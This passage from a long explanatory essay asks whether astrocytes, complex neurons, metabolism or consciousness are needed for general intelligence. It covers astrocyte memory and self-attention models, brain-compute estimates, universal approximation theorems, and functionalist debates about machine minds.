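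If a damaged copy of a 100-neuron memory has 10 neurons wrong, its overlap with the right memory (matches minus mismatches) is 90 − 10 = 80. An unrelated memory matches about half the neurons by chance, and its overlap is typically around ±10, where 10 is the square root of 100. In Hopfield's network, the right memory therefore influences each neuron 8 times as strongly as a typical wrong one. Cubing the overlaps raises that ratio to 512.

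The network can hold roughly as many memories as it takes for interference from the wrong memories to match the push from the correct one. The wrong memories push in random directions, so the total interference from K of them grows only as the square root of K. In Hopfield's network, the interference is about √K × √N and the correct push is N, so they match when K is about N. With cubed overlaps, the interference is about √K × N^1.5 and the correct push is N³, so they match when K is about N³. Constants lower the usable number but don't change how it grows with N.

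Kozachkov and colleagues count every neuron, synapse and branch as a compute unit, which makes about 2N² units for a network with N neurons. The network stores N³ memories, so the number of memories per unit grows in proportion to N. Krotov and Hopfield had earlier built a network with the same kind of capacity from neurons alone, by adding "hidden" neurons, but its number of memories per unit stays fixed as it grows.

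### Where the extra memory comes from

The count of compute units leaves out the links between branches, where the model stores its memories. Kozachkov and colleagues also count parameters, which gives a less favorable comparison. They assume that each bit of memory needs about one parameter, so K memories of N bits each need about KN parameters. If each of the N² branches has r links to other branches, the astrocyte has rN² parameters. Setting KN equal to rN² gives r = K/N.

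With 1,000 neurons and a million memories, r is 1,000. The memories contain 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1 billion bits, and the astrocyte has 1,000 × 1,000² = 1 billion links. If every branch had a link to every other, r would be a million and the astrocyte could hold a billion memories, but it would need a trillion parameters.

The astrocyte therefore reduces the number of cells but not the number of parameters. In the neuron-only version, each memory has its own hidden neuron, so a million memories need a million extra neurons with 1,000 connections each. That is again a billion parameters, which is less than 1% of the number in GPT-3. Using fewer cells helps a brain fit inside a skull, but it matters much less for a computer, which stores a number the same way whether it represents a synapse or a path that calcium takes.

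If the model is right, astrocytes contribute to human memory by holding additional adjustable numbers. Developers also add adjustable numbers when they scale up a network, so this result would make it harder to use glia to argue that scale cannot be enough.

### What the model assumes

The derivation requires symmetric synapses, meaning that the synapse from neuron i to neuron j is as strong as the one from j to i. In real brains, many pairs of neurons connect in only one direction. The derivation also requires links between branches to be equally strong both ways, which is easier to accept because calcium can diffuse in either direction.

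The links are a bigger problem because storing a million memories requires 1,000 of them per branch, and learning has to set each one separately. Calcium spreads mainly to nearby areas, and nobody has shown that an astrocyte can adjust its flow between two particular distant branches. Kozachkov and colleagues leave the real value of r to experiment. If r turned out to be a small constant, the astrocyte would store no more than an ordinary Hopfield network with the same number of neurons.

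Kozachkov and colleagues suggest keeping the links weak compared with γ, the rate at which calcium fades, so that the synapses and branches settle. But they set γ to zero when they remove the branches from the equations, and their storage rule doesn't allow both conditions. The N³ capacity thus applies to an idealised version of the network, and their simulations don't test it. In the first simulation, a network with 768 neurons stored 25 compressed images, and the paper shows it recalling four of them. Hopfield's network can hold about 0.14 random memories per neuron, which would be over 100 for a network of this size.

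The second simulation dropped the symmetry. Kozachkov and colleagues trained a network of 12,288 neurons on 5,000 small pictures to fill in patches covering roughly 40% of each image, and it succeeded. This is evidence that the symmetry is convenient but not necessary. However, to keep the network manageable, they merged all the branches that share a sending neuron, which removed most of the detailed wiring that gives the original model its capacity.

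The equations also show where the network settles, but not whether it gets there fast enough to be useful. Astrocyte calcium usually takes a second or more to rise, while people often recognise a face in less than a second. Kozachkov and colleagues started the first simulation with the astrocyte's calcium already at the level that matched the damaged image, so it did not need time to reach that level.

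Kozachkov and colleagues propose stopping calcium from diffusing inside astrocytes, which should make memory recall much worse. Mice without the IP3R2 channel are at best a partial test, because they lack the release of calcium from stores, not its movement between branches. These mice learned a water maze normally, which doesn't support the model, but Kozachkov and colleagues also cite a 2019 study that found they had impaired memory for older events. Even a clear deficit from blocking diffusion wouldn't settle whether astrocytes hold the memory, since the block might disrupt neurons that hold it instead. The evidence would be stronger if specific memories vanished while diffusion was blocked and returned intact when it resumed, in animals whose neurons could still learn and recall new things in the meantime.

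### Astrocytes and self-attention

The same equations can imitate self-attention, the central step of a transformer. Self-attention turns each piece of the input, such as a word, into three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the current word's query by another word's key gives a score for how relevant the other word is. The transformer takes the exponentials of these scores, divides them by their total so that they add up to 1, and uses the results as weights to average the values.

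Suppose the current word is "it" in "the cup fell and it broke", and consider only two earlier words. If "cup" scores 2 and "fell" scores 0, their exponentials are about 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by the total, 8.4, gives weights of 0.88 for "cup" and 0.12 for "fell", so the result contains mostly information about the cup.

In 2023, Kozachkov, Ksenia Kastanenka and Krotov published a way to build this from neurons and astrocytes, and *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* derives a version from the three equations. In the writing phase, the network goes through the words, and each synapse adds up the products of keys and values. In the reading phase, the current word's query arrives. Every branch now has an equal link to every other, so the calcium spreads until it is level throughout the astrocyte, and each synapse's strength becomes its stored sum divided by the calcium level. If the calcium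 represents the total of the exponentials (8.4 in the example), the neurons settle at roughly the weighted average that self-attention produces. The match is approximate because the network has to build the exponentials from simpler products, which generally takes many more neurons than there are numbers in a query.

The astrocyte contributes the division, which a computer does in one operation and every transformer already does. In this construction, the astrocyte doesn't work out the number it divides by. That total has to be present in its calcium at the start, and each word needs a new one, but the astrocyte takes in nothing from its synapses while the equations run. Kozachkov and colleagues don't explain how a brain would load a new total several times a second, the rate at which people read words.

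Vivet and Arenas (2026), in *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics*, try to derive the weights from the astrocytes' own behaviour. In their model, each stored memory has a gain, the amount by which astrocytes boost the synapses that serve it. The gains add up to 1, so one can grow only if others shrink. A gain grows when its "fitness" is above average. Fitness is f − T log p, where f measures how well the memory matches the neurons' present state, p is the gain, and T is a single number, called temperature, that controls how evenly the gains are spread.

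The gains stop changing when every memory has the same fitness. Then f − T log p is the same for all of them, so p is proportional to the exponential of f/T. Dividing by the total gives the same formula for the weights as in self-attention. In one simulation, 30 neurons stored 100 memories and started from a copy of one memory with six neurons wrong. The right memory has an overlap of 24 − 6 = 18 and, by the paper's formula, a match f of 18²/60 = 5.4. A memory with an overlap of 6 has a match of 0.6. At a temperature of 1, the right memory would get about 120 times as much weight as that one. At the simulation's temperature of 0.01, it gets nearly all the weight.

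Vivet and Arenas report that the model recalls crowded memories much better than Hopfield's network, and better than the model by Kozachkov and colleagues. But it also needs more storage. Each synapse in Hopfield's network holds one number, the sum of what all the memories contribute, so one memory can't be boosted separately from the others. Doing that requires a record of each memory, so 100 memories of 30 neurons take 3,000 stored values, while Hopfield's network would have at most 900 connection strengths.

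Their timing tests are more damaging to the biological reading. When the neurons were much faster than the astrocytes, as they are in a real brain, the neurons settled on a memory before the gains had changed, and the astrocytes then strengthened that memory, whether it was right or wrong. Slow gains might still help with tasks that last longer than a single recall, such as staying on a topic, but the model wasn't built to test that. Vivet and Arenas call the gain "phenomenological", meaning that it represents the combined effect of several mechanisms without describing any of them, and they acknowledge the dispute about gliotransmission.

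Both constructions show that neurons and astrocytes could carry out something like self-attention. That is weak evidence that they do, because very different components can perform the same calculation. Neuroscientists have long used neurons alone to explain a similar mathematical division in the visual cortex, where the pooled activity of many cells reduces the response of each. Stronger evidence would require showing that astrocyte calcium tracks the predicted total, and that changing the calcium shifts attention or recall as the equations predict. Such evidence would mean that transformers already perform a function that human brains get from glia.

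### How much computing the brain does

Even if a computer can copy a function in principle, doing so might take too much computation to be practical. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the computation needed. He measured it in floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition, multiplication or similar calculation on two numbers. His main method is to estimate how detailed a simulation of the brain would have to be to do what people do, then add up the operations.

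The computation needed to work out when neurons fire depends heavily on the model of the neuron. The table gives some of his figures, assuming 100 billion neurons.

| Model of a neuron | Operations for one neuron | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 every millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ |
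| Network that copies a detailed neuron | 10 million every millisecond | about 10²¹ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, and Izhikevich's model reproduces many of the same firing patterns with much less computation. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary. He finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible for the whole brain, and reaches a similar range for the signals that cross synapses. He considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough for the whole brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹.

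Computers of 2020 already covered the plausible range. A chip costing around $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, could do 4 × 10¹⁷. But Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and it leaves out training. He also assumes that a powerful enough computer could do any mental task a brain can do, so his figures can't be used to rebut someone like Atilgan, who denies this.

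### Would glia add much?

Carlsmith thinks glia, and astrocytes in particular, probably help process information, but he doubts that including them would add much to the total computation needed. Some astrocytes respond to neurons within a few hundred milliseconds, but much of their signalling takes seconds, and slower signals need fewer updates. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so if simulating each one took as much computation as simulating a neuron, the total would at most double. One estimate he cites is that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, and that neurons use 96% of the energy in the grey matter of the cortex. If glia could do most of the brain's computing with so little energy, evolution would presumably have produced far more of them.

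The energy argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because neurons spend much of their energy pumping ions back across the membrane after electrical signals and staying ready to fire. Information stored in a structure takes little energy to maintain, so an astrocyte that stored memories the way Kozachkov and colleagues propose could be important and use very little power.

Their model also weakens the argument from number, because the computation it needs depends on the number of links between branches, not the number of cells. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses has an astrocyte branch, and a simulation updates 1,000 links per branch once a second, the astrocytes alone would need 10¹⁷ multiplications per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. Storing the links at one byte each would take about 100,000 terabytes of memory. With 10 links per branch, both figures fall by a factor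 of 100. This is a rough calculation from a speculative model, but it shows how heavily the estimate depends on the unknown r. Carlsmith does mention that an astrocyte may have more connections than a neuron. His argument from speed holds up better, since updating the same links every millisecond would take a thousand times as much computation.

The experts he consulted disagreed. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, didn't think glia matter for computation in the brain. Konrad Kording would allow a factor of two for them, but said the estimates are probably already wrong by so many orders of magnitude that this makes little difference. Others doubted the simple neuron models that the low estimates depend on. Erik De Schutter said that many common simplifications lack a solid scientific basis, and Eric Jonas had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store.

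Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, thought that very simplified model neurons were unlikely to be enough. The worm has about 300 neurons, and he said that no model yet captured even half of what its nervous system does. Researchers lacked knowledge of how the cells behave. Computing power can't have been the main obstacle, because simulating 300 neurons takes little of it by any estimate in the table. Carlsmith warns that the people he spoke to were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates.

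### Copying a single neuron

The highest estimate in the table comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to imitate one neuron from the cortex of a rat. They fed random signals to a detailed simulation of the neuron at 1,278 synapses, and trained the network to predict from the same signals when the simulated cell would fire, to the millisecond. Carlsmith describes the seven-layer version in their 2020 preprint. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) gives five hidden layers for the paper published in 2021.

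Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a kind of glutamate receptor that lets in much more current when several signals arrive close together. Without these receptors in the simulated cell, one hidden layer was enough.

Needing a deep network to predict a neuron doesn't necessarily make the neuron as powerful as that network, or the brain equivalent to billions of deep networks joined together. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do whatever a supercomputer can. The number of layers measures how hard the cell is to predict, and perhaps only how hard it was for Beniaguev and colleagues, who say that a smaller network may exist. As a better test, they suggest teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can learn, like recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, who advised on Carlsmith's report, was very sceptical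 that a neuron could do it.

How complicated a neuron looks also depends on the signals it receives. Carlsmith lists a 2018 study in which Ujfalussy and colleagues gave a simulated neuron input like that in a living brain, and a far simpler model predicted its voltage with over 90% accuracy. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) used recordings of real neurons from several species and brain regions, and found that models equivalent to simple artificial units explain most of the variation in a neuron's activity. So neurons may be able to do complicated things that they seldom do in practice. Those rare cases could still be important, because Lynn's result covers only most of the variation and most of the neurons.

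Human neurons are harder to copy than rat neurons. For a paper in PNAS, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained networks of the same size to imitate 12 simulated human neurons and 12 simulated rat neurons. They scored each neuron by how badly the network imitated it, so a higher score means a more complicated cell. In their data, released as *FCI neuron TCNs* (2026), the rat neurons scored between 0.19 and 0.25 and the human neurons between 0.31 and 0.43.

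The scale of the score makes the gap look larger than it is. The score is derived from a standard measure of prediction, the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen moment when the cell fires higher than a randomly chosen moment when it doesn't. A perfect network would get 1 on this measure. On average, the networks fell short of that by about 0.003 for rat neurons and 0.006 for human ones. The error was twice as large for human neurons, but the same small network still got above 0.99 for every human cell.

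The human cells are harder to predict largely because they are bigger. According to the paper's preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the main causes are the surface area and branching of the dendrites and the number and behaviour of NMDA receptors. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026), a review, gives a total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for a human neuron in the upper layers of the cortex and 5.5 millimetres for a rodent's. In a large dendritic tree, signals on one branch can interact with each other without much influence from other branches.

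Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, notes that the work relied on simulations and that the scores depend on the network chosen as the benchmark. The title overstates the result, because comparing humans only with rats can't show that such neurons are special to humans, and nobody has tested whether the extra complexity contributes to thought.

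Each of these networks has around 15 million parameters, judging by its file size. Using one for every neuron in the brain would take a few times 10²¹ operations per second, slightly more than the amount Carlsmith thought unlikely to be necessary. That is far beyond any practical system. This approach would also be a strange way to build an intelligent machine, because it would reproduce the timing of every spike to the millisecond, including spikes that don't affect what the person does.

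The copies contain only ordinary artificial units, so a network can do what dendrites and NMDA receptors do without having either. A designer can make a network more complex by adding units or by making each unit more complicated. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) studies networks where both can vary and finds a trade-off when the total number of parameters is fixed, because more complicated units leave fewer parameters for additional simple ones.

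### What the universal approximation theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have proved in general that networks of simple units can stand in for complicated ones. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, published what are now called universal approximation theorems. A typical version covers any continuous function whose inputs stay within fixed limits. For any margin of error above zero, some network with a single hidden layer matches the function to within that margin for all such inputs.

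We can see why this works for one input by combining the units described at the start. If R(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, then the four units in R(x) − R(x − 1) − R(x − 2) + R(x − 3) make a bump that rises from 0 to 1, stays there and falls back to 0. Enough narrow bumps of the right heights, added together, can follow any continuous curve.

If an astrocyte's effect on its neurons is a continuous function of measurable quantities such as calcium and transmitter levels, approximation theorems show that some artificial network can match it to any desired accuracy. The same is true of a neuron in the prefrontal cortex. An astrocyte's response also depends on recent events, but similar theorems cover networks that carry information forward in time, at least over a limited period. So lacking a biological part does not by itself prevent an artificial network from approximating such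 a function. A critic would have to argue that the brain does something no such function describes, or that intelligence requires more than producing the right outputs.

The theorems don't guarantee that the network will be a reasonable size. Covering one input with 10 bumps takes 40 units, but covering 20 inputs equally finely requires a grid of 10²⁰ cells. Many functions of practical interest have a structure that allows a much smaller network, but the theorems don't establish whether human intelligence is one of them.

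These guarantees also don't address whether a network can learn the right function from examples, since infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of examples and differ everywhere else. They also apply only within a limited range of inputs. A network of the units above can follow a wave closely between −10 and 10, but far enough beyond that range its output continues in a straight line forever. General intelligence includes coping with new situations, which these guarantees don't cover.

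Finally, training may fail to find the right parameters for a network even when they exist. Beniaguev and colleagues ran into this problem when they copied their neuron. They first used networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, the type the theorems are usually about. They tried many deep and wide versions, but none fit well. They succeeded only after switching to a convolutional network, which still consists entirely of artificial units but applies the same small set of weights at each moment in time.

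## Philosophical arguments on whether the biological material matters

If thinking depends on what the thinker is made of, an artificial network might lack something essential even if it could approximate everything a brain cell does. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, usually by asking what makes a mental state the kind of state it is.

### Functionalism and multiple realizability

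In the 1950s, some philosophers proposed that mental states are brain states, so that being in pain is being in a certain physical and chemical condition. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975, first published in 1967) proposed instead that pain is a functional state. On this view, a state is pain because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with the creature's other states. Philosophers call this view functionalism.

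Putnam described a creature's organisation with a table that gives, for each internal state and input, the probabilities of the possible next states and outputs. The same table could describe a person, a crow or a program. For example, a card-sorter might have two states, sorting by colour and sorting by shape. After hearing "right" it stays in the same state, and after "wrong" it switches with a probability of 0.8. If the rule changes from colour to shape, the chance that it is still sorting by colour after hearing "wrong" three times is 0.2³, or 0.8%. With a switching probability of 0.2, the chance is 0.8³, or 51%, and the sorter's behaviour resembles the perseveration of patients with frontal damage.

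A defender of the brain-state theory would have to find one physical state that occurs in every creature in pain, including octopuses and any life on other planets, and that could not occur in a creature unable to feel pain. Because the theory covers every mental state, it would be refuted by a single one that has different physical bases in different species. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a state exists, and hunger in mammals and octopuses was a possible example. He admitted that he could not be sure, since separate evolution can produce similar structures, as it did with the almost identical eyes of octopuses and mammals.

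Jerry Fodor made a similar argument in 1974. Economists can state laws about payments, even though people can pay with coins, cheques or strings of shells, which have no interesting physical property in common. Fodor thought that psychology might be like this, and that even a single brain might achieve the same result by different physical means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes this as the most influential argument against the early theories that identified mental states with brain states.

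If Putnam and Fodor are right, lacking certain tissue isn't enough to rule out intelligence in a machine. But their examples don't show that a computer could perform that tissue's functions. Octopuses have neurons and glia, so their case shows at most that living tissue arranged differently from ours can produce hunger. Putnam even allowed that a body joined to a soul could have the right organisation. Functionalism therefore tells us very little about what anyone could physically build.

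Multiple realizability also poses a problem for functionalists. Jaegwon Kim argued that people who accept it must either deny that a mental state such as pain is a genuine property with its own effects, or identify that state with physical states, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*. His argument is a reason not to assume that findings about human memory or insight will also hold for a machine that does the same job by other means, though it doesn't make intelligent machines less likely.

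### How closely must a machine copy the brain?

In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that philosophers describe pain loosely enough for people and octopuses to share it, but describe brains in enough detail for human and octopus brains to differ. If philosophers used the same level of detail for both, people and octopuses would either match in both pain and brains or differ in both. Anyone who claims that a machine has the same function as a brain must therefore choose a level of detail.

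Functionalists often imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did. In Zenon Pylyshyn's 1980 version, the person keeps talking. If that is possible, a completely different material can perform the same functions.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, accepts functionalism but argues that Putnam made a poor bet when he supposed that very different materials could produce the same mental states, because a function limits which materials can perform it. For example, colour plays no part in how a brain works, but a green brain that works like ours may still be impossible, because there is probably no set of green substances that could do everything a brain does.

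Cao argues that brain functions particularly restrict which materials could perform them, because the brain's chemistry does several jobs at once. ATP, for example, serves as both fuel and signal. Nitric oxide spreads through the tissue without following the connections between neurons. Neurons also change as they work. A chip that replaced a neuron would have to detect and release the right chemicals and alter itself in the right way, at the right speed. Simulating the chemistry might be too slow, since even one interaction between two proteins takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate for less than a millisecond.

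This is a much better argument for the importance of glia than their absence from artificial networks, because it explains why a functionalist should care about them. But it works only if all this chemistry is part of the function in question. Cao mainly doubts that other materials could duplicate the whole collection of processes that make up an animal's mental life. For very specific abilities in restricted conditions, she is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about other materials. General intelligence is much broader than those abilities, so her optimism doesn't automatically extend to it. Still, a system could need to do many tasks well without needing to do them the way a brain does.

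Functionalists can reply that an answer to a problem is equally good whatever produced it. Cao thinks this confuses the output with the process, and she is right that a pocket calculator doesn't show that human arithmetic could run on silicon. But general intelligence is a matter of performance, and by that standard a calculator only has to give correct answers. Her argument makes it less likely that a computer could duplicate a human mind, but it has much less bearing on whether a computer could match a human mind's abilities.

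Another answer, from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that neurons are noisy, so the same neuron could have responded slightly differently to the same input, and a replacement only has to stay within that range. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, replies that neurons keep changing as a result of their own activity, so small differences would build up over time. They probably would, but that wouldn't necessarily make the brain less capable. The brains of identical twins also become more different over time without either twin losing general intelligence.

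In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that a system's cognitive properties depend only on how its outputs depend on its inputs, not on its internal wiring. A standard objection is Ned Block's Blockhead thought experiment, in which a machine looks up every response in a huge table. In Pelczar's version, a computer controls a body in place of its brain by looking up the body's current sensory state in a set of spreadsheets and finding the movement listed beside it. The body behaves as it would with its original brain, but it seems strange to call looking up movements thinking.

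However, Blockhead could not exist. A table with a reply for every possible message of 100 characters, using an alphabet of 30, would need about 10¹⁴⁷ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that responds well to so many situations must work out its responses in a way that needs far less storage. Its internal organisation therefore matters in practice, even if Pelczar is right that it doesn't matter in principle. But this doesn't show that the organisation has to resemble a brain's.

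### Energy and metabolism

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that functionalists had ignored energy. He reasoned that real information processing depends on energy and that energy depends on the system's material, so information processing depends on the material. Thagard recognised that dependence may not be transitive, in which case the conclusion would not follow. For example, delivering a letter depends on the van's fuel, and the right fuel depends on the van's engine, but a diesel or electric van can deliver the same letter.

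Thagard's argument works better as a point about energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cited an estimate that an artificial network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, or 25 million times as much. An animal could never find enough food to power such a brain, but a company can buy electricity. The energy demand would prevent machine intelligence only if nobody could pay for the electricity, or if the machine were too slow to be useful. Chips designed to work more like neurons can also reduce the energy needed. Thagard concluded only that we can't assume human thought would work in other materials, not that artificial intelligence is impossible.

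The need to save energy could also explain the entangled chemistry that Cao describes. An animal that needs less food is more likely to survive, so evolution should favour molecules that do two jobs at once, even if separate parts could do the same thinking less efficiently. The entanglement would then be a way to save energy rather than a requirement for intelligence.

Daniel Dennett suggested that energy might also matter because neurons have to compete for it, and that this competition may be essential for intelligence. *Questioning computationalism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the functionalist answer that programmers can simulate competition. Genetic algorithms have done this for decades by making candidate solutions compete and letting the better ones produce variations of themselves.

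Metabolism is the chemical activity by which a living thing uses energy and raw materials to maintain itself. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argues that a living system's information processing is so closely tied to its metabolism that an ordinary computer can share only the system's coarser functions. In a cell, water molecules strike each large molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Living systems also change by operating, while engineers design computers to avoid such changes unless a program calls for them.

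Functionalists can base most of their answer on that exception, because training is a program that changes a network in response to the network's errors. Godfrey-Smith himself accepts that a robot without a metabolism can really learn and perceive. His main conclusion is that he sees no reason to think conventional AI could have experiences like ours.

Atilgan connects metabolism more directly to intelligence. He says that a generally intelligent system must decide which problems matter and how urgent they are, and that people do this through hunger, fatigue and emotion. Setting priorities is a plausible requirement for general intelligence, but it is another function. Putnam had already suggested that any creature capable of pain needs a way of learning from experience and something like a preference function, which ranks possible outcomes. A robot that stops exploring to recharge its battery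 has simple priorities without being alive, and whether it could set them as well as a person is a question about its abilities.

### Proofs that computers supposedly can't reach

In *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* (*Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience*, 2025), Kirkpatrick argues that replicating humans would take a new kind of computing. Mathematicians deliberately made the theory of computation narrower than human thought, yet it became the foundation of computer science. Kirkpatrick gives two examples of what the theory leaves out: mathematicians can prove theorems that "lie outside artificial computers' logic", and neurons do more than transistors.

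Goodstein's theorem shows what a proof outside a given logic can look like. The theorem is that a certain kind of sequence always reaches zero. Each sequence starts with a whole number written using powers of 2, including in the exponents. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. A sequence that starts from 3, which is 2 + 1, continues 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. One that starts from 4, which is 2², continues with 3³ − 1 = 26, and the number of steps to zero has more than 121 million digits. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the usual axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove the theorem, though mathematicians can prove it using infinite numbers.

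But a computer is not limited to those axioms. Programmers can give it the stronger axioms that mathematicians use, and it can then check the proof or search for one. The stronger axioms have limits too, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules of this kind leaves some truths about numbers unproved. These limits would separate people from machines only if mathematicians could establish truths that no program could, and nobody has shown that they can.

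The comparison between neurons and transistors is weaker, because a computer combines billions of transistors, and networks of simple units have closely imitated a detailed model neuron. Kirkpatrick's subtitle also refers to devices that "replicate us", which is a higher standard than matching our abilities.

### Understanding and consciousness

The best-known argument against thinking machines is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common functionalist reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that someone could memorise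 the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

Even if Searle's Chinese Room argument is sound, it can't show that a machine would fail at any task, because Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker. If the questions were about physics, the room would be good at physics. Atilgan calls large language models Chinese Rooms at "trillion-parameter scale" and concludes that they can't be AGI, but this conclusion depends on his definition of intelligence, which is based on the process that produces it.

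Block's argument about consciousness starts from the fact that the systems we are sure are conscious process information by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Pelczar quotes him saying so in 2022, after a Google engineer claimed that the language model LaMDA was sentient. Block defended the importance of biology at greater length in 2025. According to Pelczar, Cao thinks biology matters because of what it does, while Block thinks it could matter to consciousness even if another material did all the same things. If Block is right, a machine could solve every problem a person can without being conscious, because lacking the biological material would not change what it does.

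Godfrey-Smith doubts that Block has found the right biological feature in the combination of electrical and chemical signalling. A purely chemical nervous system would be slow, and a purely electrical one would be hard to rewire through experience, so combining the two has practical advantages for animals. These advantages would explain why brains use both, but not why using both should produce experience.

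Godfrey-Smith suggests that large-scale electrical activity may matter instead. His *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026) distinguishes the firing of individual neurons from slower rhythms that spread across much of the brain as charged particles flow back and forth through cell membranes. These rhythms differ between sleep, waking and anaesthesia, and are related to attention, even in flies. Grabowska and colleagues (2020) showed flies a larger and a smaller object flickering at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object, but activating a reward circuit in the brain made the smaller one more attractive. The timing of a faster brain rhythm then became linked to the smaller object's flicker.

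This shows that the rhythm changes with attention, but not that it causes attention or experience. Godfrey-Smith mentions better evidence from people, whose memory can improve when electrical stimulation of the scalp makes a slow rhythm more synchronised. But memory is an ability, and a program might get the same benefit by coordinating its parts in another way. Block also objected that if these rhythms mattered so much to consciousness, flickering electric lights should have more obvious effects on what we experience.

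A computer can calculate how the rhythms behave, but Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious machine would need something like them in its hardware. He applies this mainly to feeling, and suggests that "perhaps biology matters to feeling but not to intelligence". Seth (2025) also concentrates on consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, asking whether AI might become conscious "as well as intelligent". Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on the biology of living things. Even if he is right, it does not follow that a machine must fail at intellectual tasks.

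A critic could connect consciousness to intelligence by showing that consciousness does something no unconscious process can do. People with blindsight say they can't see something but can still act on some visual information about it, so some skilled behaviour doesn't need conscious vision. But they generally do much less with this information than people who see normally. Consciousness may therefore help in ways that are hard to replace, although the brain damage that causes blindsight may also have removed processes unrelated to consciousness.

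### Aircraft and birds

Aircraft fly without feathers, and people often use this comparison to argue that machines could think without brain tissue. It works for flight because engineers know what a wing has to do. Lift equals half the air density, times the square of the speed, times the area of the wing, times a number that depends mainly on its shape and angle. Feathers matter only through their effect on such quantities. Doubling the speed gives four times the lift, so a fixed wing with an engine to supply the speed can do without flapping. Flight therefore requires certain functions, such as lift and control, but not a bird's way of providing them. (Crows make a similar point about thinking, since they hold rules in mind without a layered prefrontal cortex, though they do it with living tissue.)

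The comparison with flight doesn't show that anyone has found another route to general intelligence. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, yet inventors failed for centuries to build a practical aircraft. Nobody has an equation for intelligence that would let engineers check whether a design has everything it needs. Biology may also still be a useful guide. Wilbur Wright watched how birds twisted their wings to keep their balance, and the Wright brothers built gliders whose wings twisted too.

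The comparison also depends on how narrowly we define flying. An airliner can carry hundreds of people across an ocean, but it can't land on a branch, find its own food or heal a damaged wing. If "flying" meant doing everything a sparrow does in the air, perhaps only something very like a sparrow could do it. This is Cao's point about detail again. Machines may likewise be unable to think like people in this narrow sense, even if they can solve the same problems.

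Atilgan says that even a perfect flight simulator is not flight, which is true because flying means moving through the air. But many intellectual tasks produce information, and a simulation can produce the same information. A simulated addition of 2 and 3 still gives 5. If a program simulating a mathematician produced a valid proof, it would be just as valid as one written by a person.

### Empathy as a test case

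Cognitive empathy fits functionalism well because we can define it by what it does. A person infers how someone else feels from their words, expression and situation, then uses this to predict or respond to their behavior. A system that did this reliably, even in unfamiliar situations, would have cognitive empathy whatever it was made of.

Emotional empathy is a harder case, because sharing a feeling seems to require having one. A functionalist like Putnam could say that feelings are functional states too, so a machine with the right organisation could share them. Block and Godfrey-Smith would disagree, at least about ordinary computers. Behaviour alone can't settle this dispute. People who rate an AI's replies as empathetic are judging its words, which could be the same whether or not it feels anything.

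A machine's lack of feelings would matter for general intelligence if people had to share feelings to understand them. Someone might recognise grief partly by feeling a trace of it, and a machine without feelings would have to reach the same judgement another way. The patients studied by Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues suggest that brain damage can impair either the ability to understand feelings or the ability to share them while sparing the other, but the evidence about sharing feelings is shaky. If a machine without feelings judged other people's emotions as well as we do, it would show that a system can understand feelings without sharing them. If it judged them badly, the reason could be its lack of feelings, poor training, or trouble keeping track of what each person knows.

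## Tests of context, control and insight in language models

Neuropsychologists detect frontal damage with tests of functions such as planning and cognitive control, and researchers have given the same tests to large language models. These models are transformers trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and many now accept images too.

### Early chatbots

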